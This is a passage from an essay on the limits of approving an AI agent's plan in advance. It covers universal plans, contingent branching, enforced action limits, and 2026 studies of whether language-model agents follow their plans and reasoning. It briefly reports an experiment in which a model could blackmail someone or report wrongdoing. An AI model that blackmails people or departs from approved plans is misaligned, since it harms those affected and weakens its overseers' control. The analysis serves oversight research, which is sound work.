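An email only partly meets the conditions. The agent can show the recipients, the text and the attachments, and a reviewer may catch a wrong address or a careless sentence. But the effect of the email depends on the people who receive it, and no program can calculate that. If the agent writes to all departments to ask who still uses the old database server, it can show the reviewer the question beforehand, but not the replies or what it will do if the finance department needs the server until the end of the year.

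## Why a finite plan cannot specify everything an agent will do

The agent could write down what it will do for each possible reply from the finance department. If it did the same for every fault, delay and interruption, the reviewer could approve all of its behaviour before it sent the first email. In the late 1980s, researchers in automated planning argued about whether anyone could write such a plan.

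### A reaction for every situation

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed a planner that is given only a goal. A classical planner is also given the initial state, so it can produce a single sequence of actions. Schoppers's planner has no information about where the robot will start or what will interfere with it, so it computes a reaction for each anticipated situation. The robot then repeatedly checks which situation it is in and takes the action listed for it. In one of his examples, a baby keeps knocking over the blocks that a robot is trying to stack. A fixed sequence would fail at the first interruption, but a robot with a universal plan can look up the action for the new arrangement.

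In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg (1989) defined a universal plan as a function that gives an action for every possible situation. This is stricter than Schoppers's definition, which covers only "anticipated situations". Ginsberg objected that such a plan would usually be far too large.

### Counting the possible tables

Suppose an agent has *n* sensors and each one answers a yes-or-no question. There are 2ⁿ combinations of answers, and each combination is a situation. For the database move, the questions "Are writes off?" and "Do the records match?" give four situations. If the agent can only switch the application or wait, it can do either in each situation, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. One of them is the sensible table, which switches only when both answers are yes. In general, two actions give 2^(2ⁿ) tables:

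| Sensors | Situations | Possible tables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | a number with about 323 million digits |

A text of *m* bits can distinguish at most 2ᵐ tables. Giving each of the 2^(2ⁿ) tables its own description therefore requires some descriptions to be at least 2ⁿ bits long, one bit for every line of the table. A clever notation can make the descriptions of a few tables much shorter, but fewer than one table in 500 can have a description even ten bits shorter than 2ⁿ.

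With 30 sensors, the table has 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) lines of one bit each. A computer can easily store those 134 or so megabytes, but a reviewer who read one line per second would need 34 years. With 60 sensors, the table would take up 144 million gigabytes.

Ginsberg counted logic gates instead of bits. Each gate in his circuits is one of 16 types and has two inputs, which can come from any sensor or any gate. There are at most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ ways to wire a circuit with *g* gates, *n* sensors and a single yes-or-no output. For every table to have a circuit, this number must be at least 2^(2ⁿ), the number of possible tables. With 30 sensors, that takes about 20 million gates. Each gate's type and inputs take about 53 bits to specify, so the total is again about a billion bits.

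The calculation assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action. Ginsberg concluded that an agent in a complicated environment has to do some of its thinking after it sees what has happened. With the baby, for example, he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, depending partly on whose baby it was.

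### Why useful plans can be much shorter

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count covers arbitrary tables. Most of these prescribe unrelated actions in nearly identical situations, which nobody wants an agent to do. He pointed out that the same argument would show that vision is impossible because a picture has so many pixels.

Ginsberg's hard case was to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can start in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack of lettered blocks, and showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead's central circuit has 152 gates.

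Blockhead can be this small because it keeps track of only a few places at a time and never represents the rest of the arrangement. It marks the next letter to copy and finds a block with that letter. If other blocks are on top, it moves them to the table one by one. It then puts the block it needs on the new stack and goes on to the next letter.

The 152 gates do not include the vision system that finds and follows the blocks, and Chapman let that system read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already warned that a plan looks small if the sensors do the difficult part. But most of Blockhead's vision system is not specific to stacking blocks, so leaving it out explains only part of why the gate count is so low.

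Schoppers's own plans were also much smaller than the count would suggest. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) reports that *N* blocks have about Nᴺ arrangements, while his universal plans grow only in proportion to N³. With ten blocks, Nᴺ is ten billion and N³ is a thousand. The plans stay small because they use variables, which let one rule apply to any block that is in the way.

A short plan can therefore cover an enormous number of situations if the same rule works in all of them, but the rule has to ignore the differences between them. Blockhead moves whatever is on top of a block without identifying it, which would be a mistake if the object were a glass of water. Likewise, "delete the old copy" applies equally to a server that nobody else uses and one that the report job reads every night. A reviewer can't tell from the plan whether the ignored differences matter, because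 the plan doesn't include them.

Some planning problems are also hard to compress, even though their rules are simple. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) shows that universal plans that always reach the goal when it is reachable cannot in general be both small and quick to use, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The proof uses logic puzzles with *n* yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", that must all be true at once. All puzzles with *n* variables share one set of actions, and the initial state determines which puzzle the agent has to solve. Some actions choose a value for a variable, and others mark a condition as satisfied. A small, fast universal plan would therefore solve every puzzle of that size quickly, which would contradict the conjecture.

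Specifying every action is easy if the plan doesn't have to be both small and quick to use. A vast table is quick to look up, and a small planning program can slowly calculate each next action. But a reviewer who reads the program still doesn't know what the agent will do tonight unless she does the calculation herself. Similarly, the software and the numbers that make up the model in a language model agent are a finite description of how it chooses actions, but no reviewer can use that description to work out what the agent will do.

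The two sides disagreed less than Ginsberg's title suggests. The title called universal planning an almost universally bad idea, but Ginsberg did not object to planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies. Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) presented universal plans as a way to store reactions for classes of situations, using more memory to respond faster. Ginsberg's short rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), distinguished plans that cover all situations from stored plans that cover some. A reviewer can expect only the second kind, so she needs to know what the agent will do in situations the plan does not cover.

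### Plans with branches

If the agent asks ten departments whether they still use the old server, their yes-or-no answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and each could require a different continuation. In general, *k* successive yes-or-no observations give up to 2ᵏ branches, even if every route to the goal is short. *Computing Contingent Plans Using Online Replanning* (Komarnitsky and Shani, 2016) says that this kind of growth occurs in many standard test problems.

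Branches can often share steps. If a "yes" only requires the agent to point that department's program to the new server, ten conditional steps cover all 1,024 combinations. Komarnitsky and Shani's planner, which handles a restricted class of problems, similarly reuses a finished part of the plan wherever the same relevant facts hold. Sharing is harder when the answers interact. For instance, if the finance and sales programs must run on the same machine, the agent can't decide where to move one without considering the other.

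An online planner waits for each answer before it plans further, so it works out only the branch that actually happens instead of the full tree. This is efficient, but the reviewer can't inspect the rest of the plan in advance. It is also risky when an early action, such as deleting the old copy before all ten departments have replied, can put the goal permanently out of reach. Komarnitsky and Shani knew of no online planner that could guarantee success in such cases.

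Another approach is to limit the number of branches. Meuleau and Smith (2012), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, discuss daily Mars rover plans, which scientists and operations staff must understand, modify and simulate in limited time. Their method finds the best plan with at most *k* points at which the rover observes its situation and chooses a branch. A plan with no branch points is a fixed sequence of actions, and removing the limit allows a full policy.

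The method calculates the best plans without branches first, then uses their values to find the best plans with one branch point, and so on. If the rover can observe its situation exactly, the value of using a branch point now is

Σₛ x(s) · Vᵏ⁻¹(s)

where x(s) is the probability of situation *s*, and Vᵏ⁻¹(s) is the value of the best plan from there with one branch point fewer. The planner adds a branch where this is higher than the value of continuing without looking.

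Suppose the company allows one branch in the database plan. The copy is faulty one time in 20, the switch fails one time in 200, and continuing after either problem would be equally harmful. The branch should then test the copy. The plan still doesn't cover a failed switch, but it is short enough for the reviewer to notice the omission.

### Exceptions, side effects and things that stay the same

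Even a single action in a single situation is hard to describe completely. AI researchers distinguish three difficulties, known as the qualification, frame and ramification problems.

The qualification problem is that a list of an action's preconditions always omits something. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that a car won't start if there is a potato in its tailpipe. Drivers don't check for this, and a list that included it would still be incomplete. The annotated database plan assumes that the new server has enough space, but the copy also needs a password that hasn't expired and a server that doesn't restart halfway through. McCarthy's answer was to let a reasoner assume that nothing unusual will prevent the action unless it has evidence to the contrary. A reviewer who approves the plan makes the same assumption. Dewar's method can help her find the exceptions that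 matter most.

The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns everything an action leaves unchanged. In ordinary logic, saying that the agent checks the copy does not imply that the application still uses the old server afterwards, so somebody has to state that too. The PDDL version of the database move has 5 actions and 7 facts, which makes 35 pairs of an action and a fact. The actions' effects cover 9 pairs, and for each of the other 26 somebody would have to state that the action leaves the fact unchanged. STRIPS avoids this work with the rule that an action changes only what is on its add and delete lists.

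People reading a plan in English assume that whatever it doesn't mention will stay the same. A reviewer who sees "copy the database" will assume that the same employees can open the customer records afterwards. If the copying tool resets the permissions so that everyone can open them, she could not have objected to that change, because the plan didn't mention it.

The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects. For example, if the application switches servers but the nightly backup program does not, the backups stop being current. If the domain file contained the fact backups-current, the STRIPS rule would wrongly keep it true after the switch, because no action deletes it. A modeller could add a rule that works out whether backups are current from where the application and the backup program point, but she would first have to think of this connection, and then of whatever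 depends on the backups.

A validator cannot find any of these gaps, because its domain model has them too.

### Plans as resources for action

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are resources for action but do not in any strong sense determine its course. In one of her examples, a canoeist studies a stretch of rapids and plans to keep left, pass between two rocks and then move right. Once in the water, she responds to the current with whatever skill she has. The plan still helps her get into a good position to use that skill.

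Suchman also watched people use a photocopier with a built-in help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each copying job, and it treated what people did as steps in that plan. The machine could detect only a few of their actions. When someone misunderstood an instruction but did something the sensors could not distinguish from the correct action, the machine went on giving instructions that no longer fitted.

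In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) drew a related distinction between a plan as a program to execute and a plan as a communication, which people use much as they use instructions in ordinary language. Chapman later argued that a plan of the second kind can be much simpler than the activity it describes, because its user will act sensibly. This depends heavily on the user's judgment. "Check the copy" is probably enough for an experienced database administrator, but an agent that only counted the records could also claim to have checked it.

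Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993) that this criticism rested on too narrow an idea of planning. They said a plan can be a strategy that uses current information to choose each action, not only a fixed sequence, and that a program that manipulates symbols can follow such a strategy. They argued that Pengi, a game-playing program that Agre and Chapman had presented as an alternative to planning, also used symbols.

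If Vera and Simon are right, an agent could in principle remedy a plan that leaves too much open by writing down more of its strategy. Suchman's view implies that a longer plan will help less than one might expect, because someone still has to decide what each added instruction means in the circumstances. For software agents, Vera and Simon seem right that some procedure produces every action. But with a language model, most of that procedure is in the model rather than the plan, so Suchman's description fits what the reviewer reads.

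### Incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. A company and a builder cannot agree in advance on every event that might affect a project. Some are too unlikely to be worth the lawyers' time, some are unforeseen, and some could not be verified in court. Economists call a contract with these gaps incomplete. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that much then depends on who has the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

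Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare the objective that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract. Suppose an employer pays someone to carry boxes across a room, and there is a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it because law and custom supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes might knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to use the norms people rely on to fill such gaps, because no one can write a complete objective.

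Their argument rests on an analogy, not an experiment. Language models have since learned many ordinary norms from text, and a current model would probably avoid the vase. It is less likely to have learned a particular company's customs, such as keeping old customer records until the auditors have left.

If the database plan does not cover an event, the agent holds the residual control rights by default. The company can take them back by adding one line to the plan, such as "Before the switch, if anything happens that this plan does not cover, turn writes back on at the old server and ask." The agent still has to recognise that the event isn't covered. Armesto and Kolb suggest that when a task is underspecified, asking a question or looking up the company's rules will help an agent more than extra reasoning. This is plausible, since reasoning alone won't reveal when the auditors are leaving,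 but they present it as a hypothesis for others to test.

### Limits that apply in every situation

A reviewer who can't know everything the agent will do can still rule some actions out. "No change to any machine but these two" is a short sentence that applies in all 2ⁿ situations. A universal plan needs an entry for each situation, while a limit like this needs only a yes or no for each action. If the agent has 20 possible commands, 20 bits are enough to record which ones it may use, whether it has 30 sensors or 300. The list stays short unless the permitted commands vary irregularly from one situation to the next.

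The disadvantage is that a limit allows every action within it. An agent could respect this one and still delete the customer database from both servers. Actions within the limit can also have effects outside it. If the report job runs on a third machine, it will fail when the data on the old server disappears, even though the agent never touches that machine.

As with budgets, a program outside the agent has to enforce the limit, here by checking every command before it runs. The agent should have passwords for only the two servers, and no permission to create accounts or edit the rules. The limit must also be worded so that a program can test it. "These two" can become a pair of server addresses, and "change" can become a list of commands, but "do nothing that would upset customers" can't be translated this way. The program only has to check the next command, not predict what a whole script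 will do, which is impossible in general by Rice's theorem.

Enforcing "writes must be back on by minute 90" requires the fallback script as well as the ability to refuse commands. A series of permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an employee who may draft a payment instruction and may approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. In the database move, the agent might be allowed to delete the copy on either server, but not on both. The enforcing program then has to keep a record of the first deletion and check it before allowing the second. If several agents have access, it has to track all their deletions together.

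Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking its "delegation envelope". In their example, an agent that rebooks business trips may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It asks if the fare increase is close to that limit, and it needs approval for an international flight. If an agent cannot be certain that an action meets all the conditions, Armesto and Kolb propose that it act only when the probability is above a minimum, which rises with the seriousness of the action. The agent might need to be 90% sure before it copies a file and 99.9% sure before it deletes one. The weak point is the source of these probabilities, since an overconfident model would act when it should ask.

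Armesto and Kolb also show that making a condition stricter can only shrink the envelope, as long as the agent doesn't gain new tools or actions at the same time. A reviewer can therefore add "no deletions before Friday" without accidentally allowing something else. But she should check that a new restriction doesn't block the fallback, as a ban on all changes after minute 90 would.

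## Whether language-model agents do what their plans say

A limit only rules actions out, but a reviewer who approves the database plan also expects the agent to carry out its five steps in order. Many agents receive the plan only as text in the model's prompt, and no program checks whether the model follows it. Two studies from 2026 measured how closely agents follow such plans. In one, the agents were given a plan written by developers, and in the other they wrote their own. The results could well differ, because a model may follow instructions well but predict its own actions poorly.

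### Following a plan from the developers

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands in a software project. Its instructions include a plan with four phases for fixing a bug:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
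3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: run the new test again and write others to see whether the fix works.

They tested four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) on 497 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real projects, and 31 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Each model worked under eight conditions: the standard plan, no plan, two plans that left out a phase, two that added one, one that changed the order of the phases, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. They also ran the standard plan two more times to measure chance variation, which made 528 bug reports × 4 models × 10 rounds = 21,120 runs.

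A program assigned each action to a phase. For example, running a newly written test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation afterwards, while running the project's existing tests counts as a phase outside the plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with the program. Liu and colleagues then gave each run three scores:

- Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once.
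- Order compliance is the share of the plan's phases that first occur in the right relative order.
- Phase fidelity, a much narrower idea than fidelity in general, is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product.

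In one of their examples, the agent tries to reproduce the bug before it has looked at the code. Navigation first occurs at action 5, reproduction at action 1, the patch at action 8 and validation at action 10. In the plan's order, these numbers are 5, 1, 8, 10. The longest increasing sequence within them has three numbers (1, 8, 10), so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases occur and there are no others, so the overall score is

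(1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

The agent did not fix the bug.

The formula gives every phase the same weight, so a high score doesn't mean that a departure was harmless. Treating each step of the database move as a phase gives these scores:

| What the agent does | Phases | Order | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan and also writes a summary | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.94 |
| Deletes the old copy before the switch | 1 | 4/5 | 1 | 0.93 |
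| Skips the check | 4/5 | 4/5 | 1 | 0.86 |

The scores for a harmless summary and a dangerous early deletion differ by 0.01. The score also doesn't measure side effects, so an agent that follows the five steps gets a perfect 1 even if the copying tool resets the permissions on the customer records.

With the standard plan, Devstral-small usually went through all four phases in order, but it often ran the existing tests as well. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but frequently omitted phases or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction for easy bugs and follow the plan more closely for hard ones. The runs with reminders, which used the same four phases, had these average overall scores:

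| Model | Bugs it fixed | Bugs it did not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Compliance is a poor predictor of success for most of these models. Under the standard plan without reminders, successful runs had significantly higher compliance scores than failed ones only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini's successful runs scored slightly lower than its failed ones, though this could be chance. A likely reason is that it took shortcuts mainly on bugs it could fix anyway.

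### Changing the plan

All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, because they still worked through most of the same phases. The DeepSeek models tended to find the code, patch it and stop, and DeepSeek-R1's success fell sharply. DeepSeek-R1 had followed the standard plan least, so a plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely.

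Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. When they removed only the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed notably fewer bugs. Both models also reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan. A reviewer who strikes "Check the copy" from a plan might therefore also discourage checks that the agent would otherwise have made. The finding is less clear for DeepSeek-R1, which in 349 cases wrote its commands in the wrong format, a failure to use the tools rather than to follow the plan.

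Adding sensible steps didn't reliably help either. One version told the agents to run the project's existing tests at the beginning and the end. DeepSeek-V3 did worse with it, perhaps because the long test output distracted it from the bug. Results for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which often ran these tests anyway, changed little. Asking for a summary at the end made almost no difference except to DeepSeek-R1, which again had trouble with its commands.

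Reminders raised the success rate of all four models but improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. For the other three, the benefit must have come from something the compliance score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that reminders stop agents from exploring irrelevant parts of a project.

On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower than on SWE-bench Verified, on average across the plan versions. The models solved so few of the initial 266 problems that the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. The DeepSeek models often kept searching and patching without reaching validation. SWE-bench Pro's problems are harder, and the models are less likely to have seen them in training, so the higher compliance on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect familiarity with its problems.

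### Following a plan the agent wrote

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) write their own plans. Each model then received its plan as text and worked in a ReAct loop, in which it reasoned, took an action and read the result before reasoning again.

A rule-based program compared the plan with the actions. It discarded text that didn't describe an action and matched each remaining step to something the agent had done. A run passed only if every step had a match and the matches came in the planned order, though the agent could do other things in between. Averaged over three rounds, the pass rates were:

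| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| ALFWorld | Simulated housework | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three of the benchmarks, leaving out WebArena. Gemma 4's figure on SWE-bench, 12.1%, is below that range.

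Long plans passed much less often than short ones. These are Qwen3.6's rates by the number of steps in the plan:

| Steps | ALFWorld | Mind2Web | SWE-bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 | 66.7% | 62.4% | 47.9% | 65.9% |
| 4–5 | 36.5% | 31.5% | 22.3% | 59.1% |
| 6–7 | 9.5% | 17.9% | 13.6% | 39.7% |
| 8–10 | 1.2% | 8.6% | 5.9% | 18.4% |
| Over 10 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% |

The all-or-nothing rule explains some of this fall. An agent with a 77% chance of passing each step, however long the plan, would pass about 31% of plans with 4 or 5 steps, 18% of those with 6 or 7, and 10% of those with 8 to 10. Qwen3.6's actual figures on Mind2Web are close to these, so it was probably about as reliable per step in long plans as in short ones there. On ALFWorld, its rates fall faster than they would with a constant chance per step, possibly because each run was limited to 24 steps in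 the environment, which could end a long plan before the agent had finished it.

The pass rates are also rough because people disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and gave the same answer for 71. Their agreement was 0.35 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The program's agreement with each of them was about the same, at 0.31 and 0.34. Judging whether a whole run followed a plan is evidently much harder than classifying one action as a patch or a test, on which Liu and colleagues found almost no disagreement.

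### When a program hands out the steps

Oota and colleagues also built four executors, programs that control how the agent works through a plan. With DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, the share of completed tasks was:

| How the agent worked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ReAct loop without a plan | 44.0% |
| ReAct loop with its own plan as text | 48.0% |
| Fixed executor: hands out the steps of one unchanging plan | 55.6% |
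| Sequential executor: can revise the remaining steps as it goes | 63.3% |
| Whichever executor the model chose for the task | 72.1% |
| Hierarchical executor: splits the task into subgoals and smaller steps | 84.0% |
| Search executor: carries out several plans and picks the best result | 91.8% |

Most of the rise from 0.48 to 0.92 highlighted in the paper's abstract did not come from holding the agent to one plan. The fixed executor, which is closest to what a reviewer has in mind when she approves a plan, added less than 8 points. The search executor wrote an average of 3.3 plans per task, tried each in a freshly reset environment and had a language model judge the results. Extra attempts alone don't explain its success, since the best of three ReAct runs without a plan, chosen by the same kind of judge, completed only 52.6% of tasks. When an action can't be undone, such as deleting a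 company's customer database, this kind of search is only possible on a test copy.

Even the executors only partly enforce a plan. The fixed executor's instructions describe each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tell the model to ignore a step that doesn't match what the task needs. The program decides which step the model sees next, but the model still decides what to do. Oota and colleagues did not apply their matching rule to these runs, because they treat the order of the steps as guaranteed by the executor, which hands them out in sequence. They found that with the fixed executor, DeepSeek-V4 completed 87% of its planned steps on ALFWorld but only 30% on SWE-bench, where it finished the whole plan in 1% of tasks.

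A plan's rating was also a poor predictor of success. On ALFWorld, a language model rated DeepSeek-V4's plans for the ReAct loop at 2.84 out of 3 and its plans for the search executor at 2.53, although the search executor completed almost twice as many tasks. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's rating and success was never above 0.18.

### Why an agent departs from its plan

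A compliance score doesn't show why a step appears to be missing, and the company would respond differently to each possible cause. If the matching rule finds no sign of step 3, the check, in the log of the database move, the copying tool may already have compared every record, making a separate check unnecessary. The agent may have lost track of the plan after reading thousands of lines of output, or its training may have given it a habit of moving databases without checking them. It may have run the check with a command that the matching rule didn't cover. Or the plan may never have influenced its actions.

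Departing from a plan is sometimes an improvement, since not everything can be foreseen when a plan is written. In ALFWorld, the agent doesn't know at the start where objects are, so some of its planned steps are guesses. Liu and colleagues also found between 11 and 34 bugs per model that agents fixed only without the standard plan. Chance explains many of these, since only 4 to 16 per model remained when the researchers excluded bugs with inconsistent results. In the cases they examined, the plan had led the agent to write a faulty test, and the agent then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test.

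An agent could plausibly forget its plan in a long run, where error messages and file contents pile up after it. The effect of reminders on DeepSeek-V3 fits this explanation, but reminders hardly changed the other models' compliance, so forgetting was probably not those models' main problem.

The evidence for trained habits is stronger. Devstral-small tended to reproduce the bug first even when its plan put the patch before that step. Some agents also kept reproducing bugs after the researchers removed that phase from the plan. When an agent moves a database, a habit of checking would be welcome, but one of cleaning up old files might be dangerous.

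Matching errors can be very large. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and compared the decision each model wrote down with the one it made. When a program extracted the written decision from ordinary prose, it found a mismatch in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the models wrote their decision on a separate labelled line, the mismatch fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The first method had often picked the wrong phrase from sentences that mentioned several options, such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger". Oota and colleagues use a more careful matching rule, so their results may contain less error, but the low agreement between their human judges means the error could still be large.

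None of the seven models in the two plan studies is among the strongest of late 2026. Stronger models may follow plans more closely, but may also depart from them more often because they find a better way. GPT-5 mini's shortcuts on easy bugs suggest that both could be true.

### Whether the written reasoning guides the action

When an agent's actions don't match its plan, the most worrying explanation is that the plan never guided the agent. That possibility also makes a match less reassuring, because the agent might have done the same thing with a different plan. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), citing research from 2025, warns that an agent's plans and its reasons for using tools may be plausible justifications that don't determine the outcome. To test this, researchers can change what a model has written and see whether its next action changes too.

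In some experiments, an agent's reasoning clearly affects what it does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests an agent that can move files, some of which are locked. In one test, a file's lock changed after the agent had first read about it. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it moved the locked file in 17 pairs of cases and the unlocked one in 4. After reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 and the unlocked one in 37. Giving the model different reasoning also changed its command. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), editing the reasoning strongly redirected an agent moving around a grid. However, the agent's preference for a move usually settled well before the reasoning ended, so the last part of long reasoning may have little effect.

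Results are less encouraging for structured documents that resemble plans. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a checklist, query or similar record and then give an answer that followed from it by a fixed rule. For example, a model marked each item in a chemistry answer as true or false and added up the score. The researchers then changed an item and asked for the score again. On three of the four sets of tasks, the share of cases in which the answer matched the model's own record fell by 18 to 23 percentage points when the new answer also had to match the edited record. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, did worst when tracing what a short program does. Its answers matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but matched both that trace and the edited one in only 16%, perhaps because it could work out the answer directly from the program.

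The models were also less likely to follow an edit that corrected a mistake than one that introduced a mistake. This is a problem for reviewers, because correcting mistakes is the main reason to edit a plan. Stronger instructions helped only a little, but most of the problem disappeared when a separate tool calculated the answer from the edited record. Somov and colleagues used older models and switched off the built-in reasoning of those that had it, so current agents may follow edits more reliably.

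Edits written by researchers may make reasoning look less important than it is. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports tests in which a model could blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences inserted by hand had little effect on the decision, perhaps because the model noticed that they didn't fit and worked around them. When the model generated alternative reasoning from the same point, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail or the reporting stopped. But sentences about self-preservation had little influence under either method, so a reason that looks important to a reader may not be what drives the decision.

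Wang's poker experiments suggest that the conditions in a plan deserve more attention than its direct commands. The models nearly always carried out the decision they had written down, but that decision did not always follow from their own reasoning. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning, needed 16.7% to break even, and wrote that it should raise if the difference was more than 5 points. It then decided to call because its hand had "marginal strength". Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner made them less often.

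A database plan could go wrong in the same way. The instruction "delete the old copy if every record matches" requires the agent to apply a rule, unlike the direct command "delete the old copy." The agent might find three mismatched records out of a million, decide they are insignificant, and faithfully carry out its decision to delete. This is another reason to have a separate program block the deletion until the records match.

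For the other steps, the company could have the agent label each command with the number of its step. Wang's results suggest that explicit labels would make the log much easier to match with the plan. But the labels would still be only the agent's own claims.

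## Ambiguity and omission in plans written in plain English

English is the only format discussed so far that both the programmer and the sales manager can read, and everyday assistants usually present their plans in it. But an English plan has no validator, so the reader has to find its faults.

### Six errands with an assistant

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six tasks: making two currency trades, paying a credit card bill, arranging a television repair, setting alarms, booking a return flight and planning a week in Japan. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan, then converted each main step into one tool call. The bank, the airline and the other services were simulated.

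Participants who were involved in planning could add, delete, split or reword steps. Those involved in execution saw each action before it ran and could approve it, comment on it or replace it. Each participant worked in one of four combinations:

| Planning | Execution | Participants | Errands with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | 63 | 54% |
| Automatic | User involved | 64 | 53% |
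| User involved | Automatic | 61 | 47% |
| User involved | User involved | 60 | 56% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the averages combine errands that went very differently, so the next table gives the results by errand. He and colleagues rated plans from 1 (fails to cover the request) to 5 (covers everything in enough detail). The ranges are for the two groups that could edit the plan, and the trust column covers the 127 participants who could not.

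| Errand | Original plan | After editing | Trusted the original plan | Correct, fully automatic | Correct, user involved in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

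Editing improved only the currency plan. The original plan put both trades under one main step, and because the assistant makes one call per step, it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Splitting the step would have fixed this, and a tutorial had explained the one-call rule, but most participants who could edit the plan left the step unchanged.

Participants made all three perfect plans worse. The damage was greatest for the alarms, where only 75% of results were correct when people edited the plan and then let it run. Across all errands, participants deleted steps 394 times and added steps 183 times. Some deletions were right because, for instance, the repair plan ended with a superfluous step that led the assistant to send a second repair request. But the assistant took details such as times and dates from the sub-steps, so a participant tidying up the plan could easily remove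 something the assistant needed.

The Japan errand failed for a different reason. Its plan was correct and included a step for the user to choose an itinerary, but in automatic runs the assistant chose one itself, usually one that did not fit the request. Participants who were involved in execution could correct this, though fewer than a quarter ended up with the right trip. Across all six errands, about a third of the runs with a perfect plan still gave a wrong result.

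### Trust in good and bad plans

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The reported averages imply that the 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted 333 of the 381 flawed plans they saw and 333 of the 381 perfect ones. Both are 87%, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was good.

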